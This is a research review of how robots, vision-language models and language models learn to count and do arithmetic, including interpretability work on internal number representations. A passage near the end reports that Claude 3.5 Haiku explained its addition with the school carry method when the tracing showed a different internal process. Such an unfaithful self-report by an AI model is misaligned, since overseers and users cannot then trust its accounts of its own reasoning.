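In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) had a network count real objects. They mounted a camera on the wrist of a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. One to ten coloured balls lay in an area of 90 by 60 centimetres. The arm moved to each ball in turn along a programmed path, and at each ball it recorded an image and the positions of its joints.

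The network did not control the arm. It learned afterwards from the recordings, of which 946 were for training and 242 for testing. At each step, AlexNet turned the image into 256 numbers, and a small network turned the positions of two joints into another 256. All of these went into a recurrent network, a type that keeps a memory from one step to the next. After the last ball, the network chose a number from one to ten. It also had to predict the joint positions at every step, so training reduced two errors at once:

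$$L = L_{\text{count}} + \lambda L_{\text{movement}}$$

Here *L* is the total error, and λ sets how much the movement predictions matter.

Shangguan and colleagues compared this network with two that received only images. One received the last image of each recording, and the other received the average of what AlexNet extracted from all the images. Some versions started with a pretrained AlexNet, which had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. The table shows how often each network gave the right number, averaged over three runs.

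| Network | 94 training recordings | 472 | 946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without pretraining* | | | |
| Images and movements | 90.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Images and scrambled movements | 90.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Last image only | 75.4% | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Average of all images | 77.9% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| *With pretraining* | | | |
| Images and movements | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Images and scrambled movements | 96.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
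| Last image only | 60.6% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Average of all images | 61.0% | 81.8% | 91.9% |

The paper's headline result is that, with a tenth of the training data, the network with movements reached 96.8% accuracy and the one with only images reached 60.6%. Both networks were pretrained, which improved the one with movements but lowered the accuracy of the one with only images by about 15 percentage points. Without pretraining, the comparison is 90.1% against 75.4% or 77.9%, a difference of 30 to 36 of the 242 test recordings. With all the data, the difference is only six to nine recordings. Movement was therefore associated with faster learning, but a network given only the last image could learn nearly as well from more examples.

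### Scrambled movements and the meaning of grounding

In the scrambled versions, the researchers swapped the joint positions between recordings. The network might receive pictures of six balls but have to predict the movements from a recording with two. Its movement predictions got worse, as they should have, but it counted just as well. (The paper's methods section describes the same networks differently, as trained with and without the movement task. On either description, correct information about movement was not what helped.)

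Whatever the network gained from movements taken from a different recording was not grounding, because those movements cannot connect "six" to a particular set of six balls. The images did match the numbers, so the network's answers may be grounded in the images.

Shangguan and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that movement works as a "structural prior" rather than a source of information, meaning that the extra task pushes the network towards better-organised internal states. This is a much weaker claim than the embodied view makes, since a task that has nothing to do with a body might then help equally well.

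Even the extra task may not explain the advantage, because the networks differed in more than movement. Only the network with movements had a recurrent memory. Each recording also had one step per ball, so a network with a memory could in principle find the answer by counting steps, without using the pictures or the joints. The two comparison networks could not do this, since one received a single image and the other an average, from which the number of images cannot be recovered. Scrambling the movements would not remove this shortcut.

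The network's memory behaved much like a step counter. Its state moved round a circle from ball to ball and stopped about 31 degrees further on for each additional ball. Shangguan and colleagues compare it to a clock that tracks progress through a sequence. But the parts of the images that most affected the network's answers were mostly the balls, so it probably did not ignore the pictures entirely.

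A fairer comparison would give the same recurrent network images without movements, or make the arm visit some balls twice so that the number of steps no longer revealed the answer. The paper reports neither test, and without them the experiment cannot show that movement helps a machine learn to count.

The arm also did one of the hardest parts of counting for the network, because the programmed path visited every ball exactly once.

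### One number at a time

The network with movements learned the numbers in order. It learned almost nothing for the first 20 to 50 passes through the data. It then learned one, then two, then three, with almost no correct answers for numbers it had not yet reached. The networks with only images were partly right about all the numbers from early on, as an estimator would be. The network with movements learned the numbers in the same order even when each pass began with ten balls and worked down to one.

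Shangguan and colleagues compare this order with the stages children go through as subset-knowers. The order has simpler explanations, which they partly acknowledge. The data had 405 recordings of one ball and only 40 of ten, so the network had far more practice with small numbers. Short sequences are also easier to learn than long ones.

The network's progress also showed nothing like the change children make from knowing a few number words to having a procedure that works for all of them. It kept learning one number at a time up to nine and had lasting trouble with ten, at least in the pretrained version.

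### Actions that add or remove something

Movement can also carry information about number. Kondapaneni and Perona simulated a child who puts an object in a bowl, takes one out, or just shakes the bowl. Their network received one picture from before each action and one from after it, and learned to tell which of the three actions had happened. The pictures showed at most three small squares, and the network received no labels giving their number. Scrambling the actions would leave this network nothing to learn, because "put" means that the second picture has one more object than the first.

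The network was wrong less than 1% of the time with up to three objects. It also arranged the pictures internally along a line from fewest objects to most, and the order held for new pictures with as many as 30. Pictures with zero to about six objects formed separate clusters, one for each number, while the clusters for larger numbers overlapped. A picture's position on the line gave a fairly accurate estimate of how many objects it contained, though the estimates were slightly too low for large sets, as people's tend to be.

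This is better evidence than the robot arm provides that actions could teach a learner something about quantity. But the network had no body, and the researchers supplied the name of each action. It also had the same limit as the human approximate system. As the number of objects rose above three, it got worse at telling whether one had been added or removed, even though it could still estimate how many there were. It learned that amounts have an order, but not that every number has an exact next one.

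*Exploring Early Number Abilities With Multimodal Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2024) tested what number symbols add to learning from images and movement. A network that controlled a hand on a screen learned 35 tasks from 10,000 demonstrations each. The tasks included reciting numbers, touching a given number of objects and putting sets in order. Three copies of the network learned all the tasks and averaged 93% correct. A fourth learned only the tasks without numerals or number words.

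| Task without symbols | Trained with symbols | Trained without symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the larger of two sets | 99% | 99% |
| Choose the smallest of three sets | 95% | 87% |
| Put two to four sets in order | 83% | 64% |
| Sort objects by their physical size | 86% | 79% |

Training with symbols made no difference to comparing two sets but helped a good deal with ordering several. Similarly, without number words, people can compare amounts but find it hard to keep track of several exact ones. Some of the benefit must have another cause, because the network trained with symbols was also better at sorting objects by size, where number is irrelevant. The network trained with symbols had also practised more tasks, and there was only one network without symbols to compare it with.

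### Models that take images and text

All these networks were small and learned a narrow set of tasks. Vision-language models are much larger and learn from enormous collections of images and text. The text contains the count list, and the images show objects to count. If text models lacked only images, we might expect vision-language models to count well.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on 682 images: 302 pictures of dots, 180 photographs with two to ten objects, and 200 with eight to 80. Not every model received every image. For each model, the researchers found the largest number of dots up to which it gave the exact answer at least 80% of the time. They also let the models mark objects, as children do by pointing. A model could specify locations in the image, and a simple program put a numbered tag at each one and returned the picture.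 The program could not recognise objects, so the model had to find them itself.

| Model | Exact up to (dots) | 2–10 objects: no tags, then tags | 8–80 objects: no tags, then tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74%, 76% | 22%, 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59%, 68% | 14%, 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62%, 58% | 11%, 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66%, 79% | 25%, 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71%, 71% | 23%, 22% |
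| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67%, 66% | 12%, 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74%, 82% | 24%, 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92%, 90% | 51%, 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89%, 87% | 52%, 45% |

All the models were nearly perfect with up to four dots, but six of the nine were unreliable above seven. Some of these limits are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from three to 20 dots for Grok 4.20 and from 50 to 200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the gap between the weakest and strongest models is much too large to be due to chance.

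The figures also don't measure what a model can tell at a glance, because some models produced hidden reasoning before answering. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced about 480 tokens of it, and over 3,000 for 150 dots. Such reasoning didn't guarantee success, since Grok 4.20 typically produced about 1,900 tokens and had the lowest limit.

Tags rarely helped. In the photographs, only Qwen3-VL-32B improved reliably, and only with two to ten objects. With dots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5 mini fell from 48% to 18%.

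### Which part of counting fails

The tags were more useful for finding out why models miscount. The researchers knew where most of the objects were, so they could check each model against the principles of counting. GPT-5 mini often failed to give each object exactly one tag, because it could not point accurately. Even the tags that counted as hits were typically off by 4% of the image's shorter side. In the dot pictures, which were 768 pixels wide, that is about 31 pixels, more than twice a dot's 14-pixel radius. Gemini 3.7 Flash was typically off by about one pixel.

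When models that could point well made errors in crowded photographs, they mostly skipped objects and seldom tagged the same object twice. Jia and colleagues note that children also skip objects more often than they count them twice. Some of the models' apparent omissions may be valid tags placed away from the reference points, which mark only the approximate centre of each object.

Gemini 3.7 Flash followed the cardinal principle 90% of the time, giving its number of tags as the total, but Grok 4.5 did so only 37% of the time. Departing from the tags was often sensible, because when a model's answer and its number of tags differed, the answer was closer to the true number in 83% of cases.

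The total should also be the same whichever object comes first. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tagged the same dots in opposite orders, it gave the same total for 44% of pictures, compared with 65% when it repeated the same order, so reversing the order clearly made it less consistent. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same total 86% of the time in opposite orders and 87% in the same order.

A model might also guess a total first and then draw that many tags, which would only look like counting. To test this, the researchers secretly removed a correct tag before returning the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash put the missing tag back in 84% of trials, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. The two Gemini models usually gave the number of tags visible at the end, so they seem to have read their answers from the tags.

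Even the best models do not always count when they appear to. Jia and colleagues looked at 30 answers in which Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote out its reasoning about pictures of 80 or more dots. In six, it tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exactly right. In the other 24, it split the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. Only eight of those were right, and the errors came from the estimates rather than the addition.

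Most of these models therefore do not count reliably, even though they have both images and number words. The two strongest gave exact answers for most pictures of up to about 150 plain dots and for about nine in ten photographs of two to ten objects. They were correct for only about half the photographs with eight to 80 objects, and about a fifth of those with more than 60. Jia and colleagues did not test the newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they used low reasoning effort where a model allowed it, so the best current systems may well do better.

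## What language models do with numbers and how they do it

Language models are generally much better at calculating with numerals than at counting objects in pictures. The newest models make so few mistakes with ordinary sums that researchers often learn more from smaller or older ones, which make enough errors to show patterns. Many of these are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their internal calculations. These findings may not hold for the newest models.

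### Comparing written numbers

People show a ratio effect even with written numbers, though mostly in speed rather than accuracy. They compare 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2. The usual explanation, described in *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), is that people convert numerals into amounts on a mental scale where larger numbers lie closer together.

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, so its speed doesn't indicate how hard a comparison is. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured accuracy instead. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, answered 1,500 questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is the larger quantity. Llama was right 75.2% of the time when one number was 5% larger than the other, and 89.2% when it was three times as large. From these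 scores Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B, which also showed a ratio effect, with a Weber fraction of 0.18. Mistral didn't show this effect, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers.

The models match people less closely than their Weber fractions suggest. With *w* = 0.20, the standard model of the approximate number system predicts a score of 57% when the numbers differ by 5% and almost 100% when one is three times the other. Llama scored much higher than predicted on the hard questions and lower on the easy ones. It must have had more exact information about close numbers than an estimate would give. Its mistakes on easy questions probably had another cause, such as failing to convert "three dozen" into 36. The Weber fractions are also very uncertain, with 95% confidence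 intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

When the questions used ordinary numerals, Llama was right 99.9% of the time, which was too accurate for a ratio effect to show. Mistral scored 50% because its answers depended on the order of the options rather than on the numbers.

### Exact answers with and without written working

Multiplication is a hard test for a model that has to answer at once, because it can't write down the partial results. In 23 × 47, the columns depend on each other like this:

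- units: 3 × 7 = 21, so write 1 and carry 2
- tens: 2 × 7 + 3 × 4 + 2 = 28, so write 8 and carry 2
- hundreds: 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so the answer is 1,081

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives the general rule. If *s* is the sum of the digit products that belong to column *k*, and *r* is the carry from the column to its right, the digit in column *k* is

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10$$

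where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by ten. Each digit therefore depends on all the products in its own column and in every column to its right. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the 16 products. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to take account of all the carries before it produces the first digit.

UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that small models, with two to 12 layers, got fewer than 1% of four-digit multiplications right after standard training. Large models have improved quickly. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that, without writing out their working, GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit multiplications right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%.

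The newest models can handle much longer numbers when they write out their working. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested models on 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with two to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. They got every multiplication right and made mistakes only in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones, and it had not run out of space for its working.

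Mohsenvand's own system solved all 220, although it uses a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that could solve only 23 alone. A conventional program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three squares at a time. For addition, the squares hold two digits and any carry. The model answers with a digit, a new carry and the next operation, and the program records these and moves on. Each digit square can hold any of ten digits or a blank, and there may or may not be a carry, so addition needs only 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 views. All the procedures together need 2,446. Mohsenvand trained the model on every view and then checked it on every one, which guarantees correct steps for numbers of any length as long as the program works properly.

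The program does an important part of the job by keeping track of the place, much as the robot arm's programmed path did in Shangguan's counting experiment. Still, the system shows that a learner can calculate exactly while knowing little about quantity. It needs only a small table of digit facts, a fixed procedure and a written record, and nothing in the 242 views for addition indicates how large a number is.

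### Wrong digits that are odd or even like the right ones

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, looked for patterns in the mistakes of five small models. They gave each model 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four digits and did not let it write out any working. They checked whether each wrong digit matched the correct digit in being odd or even. For example, 47 × 68 is 3,196. An answer of 3,176 has a wrong tens digit, but 7 is odd, like the correct 9. Four of the nine possible wrong digits pass this test, so guessing would produce a match about 44% of the time.

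| Model | Wrong tens digits that matched (odd or even) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The figure for Qwen3.5-2B is based on 3,542 wrong digits, so chance can't explain it. Internally, the model apparently computes a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. But Gemma and Llama don't show this pattern, possibly because they made too many mistakes, so it is not a general fact about language models.

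Carrying seems to cause other errors. Of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one, as they would be if the model had lost or added a carry. Wen and colleagues had earlier found that mistakes in long additions cluster where a column is close to producing a carry. Bolton and colleagues did not find this clustering in multiplication.

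Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the right ones by only 1.1% on average. Bolton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model usually gets the size of the answer right, and it does. But this is weak evidence that the model has a separate sense of size, because a wrong tens digit hardly changes a number in the thousands. For example, 3,176 is within 1% of 3,196.

### Puzzles that leave out the operation

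In all these tests, the model was told what to do with the numbers. Number words often combine numbers without stating the operation. The French word for 29, *vingt-neuf*, means 20 + 9, while the Bengali word means 30 − 1 and the word in Birom, a Nigerian language, means 2 × 12 + 5. In linguistics competitions, school students solve puzzles by working out such systems from a few examples.

Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, used ten of these puzzles, each from a different language. They replaced the words with single letters or invented words so that the models could not simply recognise them. Here is a very simple puzzle of this type, which GPT-4 could solve:

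- A B = 51
- A C = 57
- D B = 41
- D C = ?

The answer is 47, which follows from taking A as 50, B as 1, C as 7 and D as 40, and adding. The competition puzzles are harder because they combine several operations. The researchers gave the models each puzzle with the operations unmarked, with familiar signs such as + and ×, and with unfamiliar signs or words.

o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, solved nearly all the puzzles when they used familiar signs for the operations. It did much worse without signs, and unfamiliar signs did not reliably help. A smaller DeepSeek model also did much better with familiar signs. The models could evidently do the calculations but had trouble working out which ones to do. On the puzzles without signs, naming the language helped o1-mini more than explaining that operations might be hidden, perhaps because the name let it draw on what it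 had learned about that language.

Hughes found almost the reverse in schoolchildren, who understood that bricks had been added or taken away but did not use + or − to record it. The comparison is limited because a competition puzzle is much harder than watching someone add bricks. Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested only two models on the ten puzzles and did not test people on the rewritten versions.

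Newer models can learn an unfamiliar number system from a few examples. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six systems of number names so that no model could have seen them before. One puts the units before the tens, like "four and twenty" in older English. Another changes the word order for some multiples, so that "one thousand" is followed by "thousand two". The researchers gave the models about 50 examples and asked for the names of 500 other numbers below a million.

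Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did very badly on three of the six systems when it reasoned in words. When it wrote a program to produce the names, it got almost none completely right. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no mistakes on four of the systems. Its apparent mistakes on the other two came from the researchers' error. They meant to give "one" a special position before "thousand", but their rule did the same with every multiplier that begins with the digit 1, such as 163. Opus 4.8 applied the rule they intended. The researchers had also left out examples that might have revealed the error.

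Li and Sproat point out that the intended rule is more natural, because many languages treat "one" specially. Opus 4.8 therefore filled a gap in the examples with a sensible assumption about how number systems work, as a child must do to extend the count list. But it could have learned that assumption from text about many languages, while most children learn to count after hearing far fewer words, often in only one language. The test also differs from the competition puzzles, because the models were given the value of every example. It shows great progress with number names, but does not directly show that newer models can solve the puzzles that o1-mini failed to solve.

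### From patterns to causes

Tests like these can't show how a model reaches an answer. Researchers can look for patterns in its internal values, but a pattern may have no effect on what the model does. Cacioli found that in all three models in the comparison study, the internal distance between successive numbers shrank as the numbers grew, like marks on a logarithmic scale. Mistral had this pattern but could not choose the larger of two numerals.

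Cacioli also changed Llama's internal values along the direction that represented size. Size was represented most clearly in later layers, but changes there made almost no difference to the answers. In an early layer, where size was represented less clearly, similar changes shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as changes in a random direction. To find out which representation a model uses, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the answer changes.

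### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open-weight models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Inside such a model, thousands of values represent each number. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could approximate these values for a number *a* by mixing just nine quantities. One is *a* itself, which gives the number's size. The other eight are the cosine and sine

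$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A cosine and sine together give a position on a circle, and the period is the number of steps needed to go all the way round. With a period of 2, odd numbers are on one side of the circle and even numbers on the other. With a period of 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a place. If one adds the steady increase in size, the numbers wind upwards like a spiral staircase, and this shape is called a helix.

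Adding numbers on a circle means adding angles. On the ten-step circle each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Together they make 432°. Taking away a full turn of 360° leaves 72°, the place of 2, which is the last digit of 12. A network can get this result without working out any angles, by using the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

For 7 + 5, the cosines are −0.309 and −1, and the sines are −0.951 and 0. The formula gives 0.309, the cosine of 72°. A matching formula gives the sine.

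The other parts of the code distinguish numbers that share a last digit. The 100-step circle puts 2 and 12 in different places, but all four circles return to the same position after 100 steps, so only the size term separates 12 from 112.

Several circles are useful because internal values are imprecise. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on the 100-step circle but 36° apart on the ten-step circle, so an error just large enough to confuse 12 with 13 on the 100-step circle would not confuse them on the ten-step circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because the size term alone is too imprecise for exact sums. With only that term, a model could only approximate sums, much as a person estimates a number of dots.

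### Testing whether the model uses the helix

The main test replaces the model's internal values for one number with its values for another. For example, while the model calculates 3 + 5, the researcher replaces its values for 3 with those it had for 7 in 7 + 5. If the answer moves from 8 towards 12, those values carry the number that the model adds. The researcher then repeats the test using only the values that the helix formula gives for 7. If the answer still moves towards 12, the formula has captured what the model uses.

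The table shows how much each replacement raised GPT-J's internal score for the new answer, measured at the layer where that replacement had the largest effect. The general summary comes from a standard statistical method that compresses the values without assuming any circular structure.

| Task | All the original values | Helix | General summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
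| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Whether *a* is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Find *x* if *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the original values. The circles without the size term had 82%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the fitting method alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the model's values damaged addition about as much as removing all the values for that number. The helix fits multiplication and division less well, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has other parts.

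Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for both numbers to the last position in the problem. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the first two helices, so the trigonometric identity is only a likely explanation of how the model combines them.

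They also doubt that every model adds this way. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. All three represent a number such as 42 as a single token, but some other models split it into digits and need a further method to combine them.

Evidence from more models suggests that wave-like codes are common but not essential. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from a model's internal values. They trained it on the embeddings of most of the numbers from 0 to 999 and tested whether it could identify the rest. A probe that assumed a wave pattern did better than one that assumed a straight line, and it was almost always right for nearly all the models, which ranged from 1 billion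 to 72 billion adjustable values.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little sign of waves, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong.

In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe decoded the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The inexact embeddings therefore caused some of the errors, though most remained.

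### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older and smaller models, adds 36 and 59 when it gives the answer directly. The researchers traced which internal components influenced the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

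Claude 3.5 Haiku can also apply the addition facts in its last-digit component outside written sums, at least in a kind of text that is common in its training data. For example, the component was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. Nothing in the reference indicates that it calls for addition, but the journal's volumes began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

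The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's calculations, even for short questions. Its results still broadly agree with the helix research, since both found information about size and the last digit. Neither study shows how the newest models add.

People also combine estimates with remembered facts. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head might recall that 6 and 9 make 15, see that the total must be a little under 100, and settle on 95. But the person can also estimate quantities without numerals, and that kind of estimate would be too rough for this method. For an adult with a *w* of 0.12, the error in adding 36 dots and 59 dots would be

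$$0.12 \times \sqrt{36^2 + 59^2} \approx 8.3$$

Knowing that the answer ends in 5 helps only if the estimate is within about five of the right total, which would happen about 45% of the time. The model's rough path has to be considerably more precise than that. The path also starts from numerals, and the tracing does not show that it is connected to any ability to judge how many things are in a set.

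People also usually have some idea of how they did a sum. The coconut seller in Recife, for example, could work out the price aloud, three coconuts at a time. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the tracing showed no such steps. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them because text rarely describes how to produce an answer in a single step. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it did the sum, even though the method it describes is correct.

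## Training experiments that change what a text model sees

Researchers can find a helix or a last-digit path inside a finished language model, but they usually can't tell which features of the training text produced it. To find out, they have to train their own models and change the text. They can scramble the numerals but keep the words, remove one digit from every sum, or leave out language altogether. These experiments test causes more directly than studies of finished models do, just as teaching trials test them more directly than comparisons between existing groups of people.

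### Waves in the raw counts

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their tokenizer turns each whole number from 0 to 999 into a single token, so the token for 347 doesn't show that the number ends in 7 or comes just before 348.

Fu and colleagues looked for repeating patterns in the embeddings, taken in numerical order. They found strong repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every system that had learned from ordinary text, from large language models to older methods that record little more than which words occur near each other. They found the same repeats without any model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the text.

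The list has this pattern largely because people favour round numbers. *The compositional nature of number concepts* reports that in many languages the frequency of number words falls roughly with the square of the number, with local peaks at round numbers such as the tens. Peaks at every tenth number give the list a wave with a period of ten, so such a wave in a model's embeddings may reflect only how common each number is.

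To test whether the models had learned more than this, Fu and colleagues trained probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after dividing by ten is the last digit. The probe predicted this digit correctly about 87% of the time for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. For an LSTM, an older design trained on the same text, the probe did no better than chance, although the LSTM's embeddings had an even stronger wave at ten.

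A simple example, adapted from Fu and colleagues' proof, shows how this can happen. Suppose each number has a position on a line given by

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the rest of the number, which for 347 are 7 and 34. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.001, numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, so a probe can easily separate them from the others. If *B* is 20, 7 is at 7, 17 is at 27 and 27 is at 47, with numbers with every other ending in between. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches, so it can't score more than 10.9%.

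The wave at ten is equally strong in both cases. Its strength depends on how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, but a probe works only if the members of each group are also close together, and in the LSTM they were too spread out. When the researchers added shortcuts that carry information past each layer, the probe's score on the LSTM rose to about 45%. The text had contained the information, but the original network had not organised it in a way the probe could read.

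A wave in the embeddings is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about number. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is stronger evidence, because replacing it changed the model's answers.

### Numerals in the wrong company

Fu and colleagues then trained the same transformer under different restrictions. In one version, they replaced the numerals in each document with a run of numerals from other documents, kept in order, so that the numerals still had realistic neighbouring numerals but no longer matched the words. In another, they drew every numeral at random, preserving only how common each number was. In a third, they left the text alone but divided it into segments with a limited number of numerals, and the model could not connect one segment with another.

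The table converts their scores, which correct for guessing, into the percentage of last digits that the probe read correctly.

| Training condition | Last digits read correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 87% |
| At most eight numerals per segment | 79% |
| Text in stretches of 64 tokens | 75% |
| At most two numerals per segment | 58% |
| One numeral per segment | 51% |
| Text in stretches of two tokens | 47% |
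| Numerals swapped between documents | 36% |
| Numerals drawn at random | about 10% |

The waves at 2, 5 and 10 appeared after every change, even the random draw. But the probe could read nothing from the model trained on the random draw, so the frequency of numbers alone did not teach the model which ones share a last digit. It learned that from the numerals and words around each number. Other numerals helped, perhaps through runs such as 11, 12, 13. Words helped more, since a model that never saw two numerals together still reached 51%. In English, for example, "roughly" is more likely to come before 350 than before 347, and many prices end in 99.

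*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory of why patterns in which words appear together lead to circles and waves in a model's representations. January and March appear together about as often as April and June, because the frequency depends mainly on how far apart the months are. In a table of counts like this, the main patterns are waves, and a network that compresses the table will tend to keep them. The theory also predicts that the shape survives considerable damage to the counts, because many words contribute to it.

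A text model can thus learn to group 27, 347 and 907 together without seeing their digits or handling any objects. But their shared last digit is a feature of decimal notation. The probes were near chance at identifying remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which can't be determined from the last digit. A child who deals out seven sweets equally to three people and has one left over encounters a remainder that doesn't depend on how the number is written.

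Larger models do better. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion adjustable values, has scores that correspond to about 87% correct for remainders after dividing by 7 and 93% after dividing by 9. It also learned from far more text than the small models, so it's unclear whether size or extra data made the difference.

The structure may also help with addition. After extra training on sums, the model first trained on ordinary text improved much faster than the one first trained on random numerals. However, random numerals also remove everything else that text can teach about number, so the advantage may not come from last digits.

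### Training on nothing but sums

Fu and colleagues also trained models on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into blocks of three digits. To add the blocks 700 and 500, the model had to write 200 and carry 1, because each block returns to 0 when its sum reaches 1,000. These models developed the same waves, and the probe read the numbers' last digits almost perfectly.

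When every number and answer was below 1,000, each was a single token, and no token's value had to restart from zero after 999. The embeddings differed from run to run, and probes could not recover the last digit from any of them. At least one of these models still learned to add pairs it had not seen in training, so a network can do such sums without grouping numbers by their last digit.

The notation also determined which remainders the models learned. Models trained on sums in base 10 learned remainders after dividing by 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15. Those trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, which lets the network split the problem into two smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2. They tested just three bases, so this explanation is uncertain.

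### Sums without zero

Carey's bootstrapping theory holds that children use symbols they don't yet understand as placeholders for new concepts. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (*Nothing from Something*, 2026) tested whether a network could do something similar with zero. They trained models on 10,000 sums, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, in which no term or answer was zero. The digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. They then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

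The main model had 124 million adjustable values, the same size as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. One version learned only the sums. Another learned first from a large collection of web text with the mathematics filtered out, and a third from unfiltered text. The researchers also trained a much smaller model on the sums alone.

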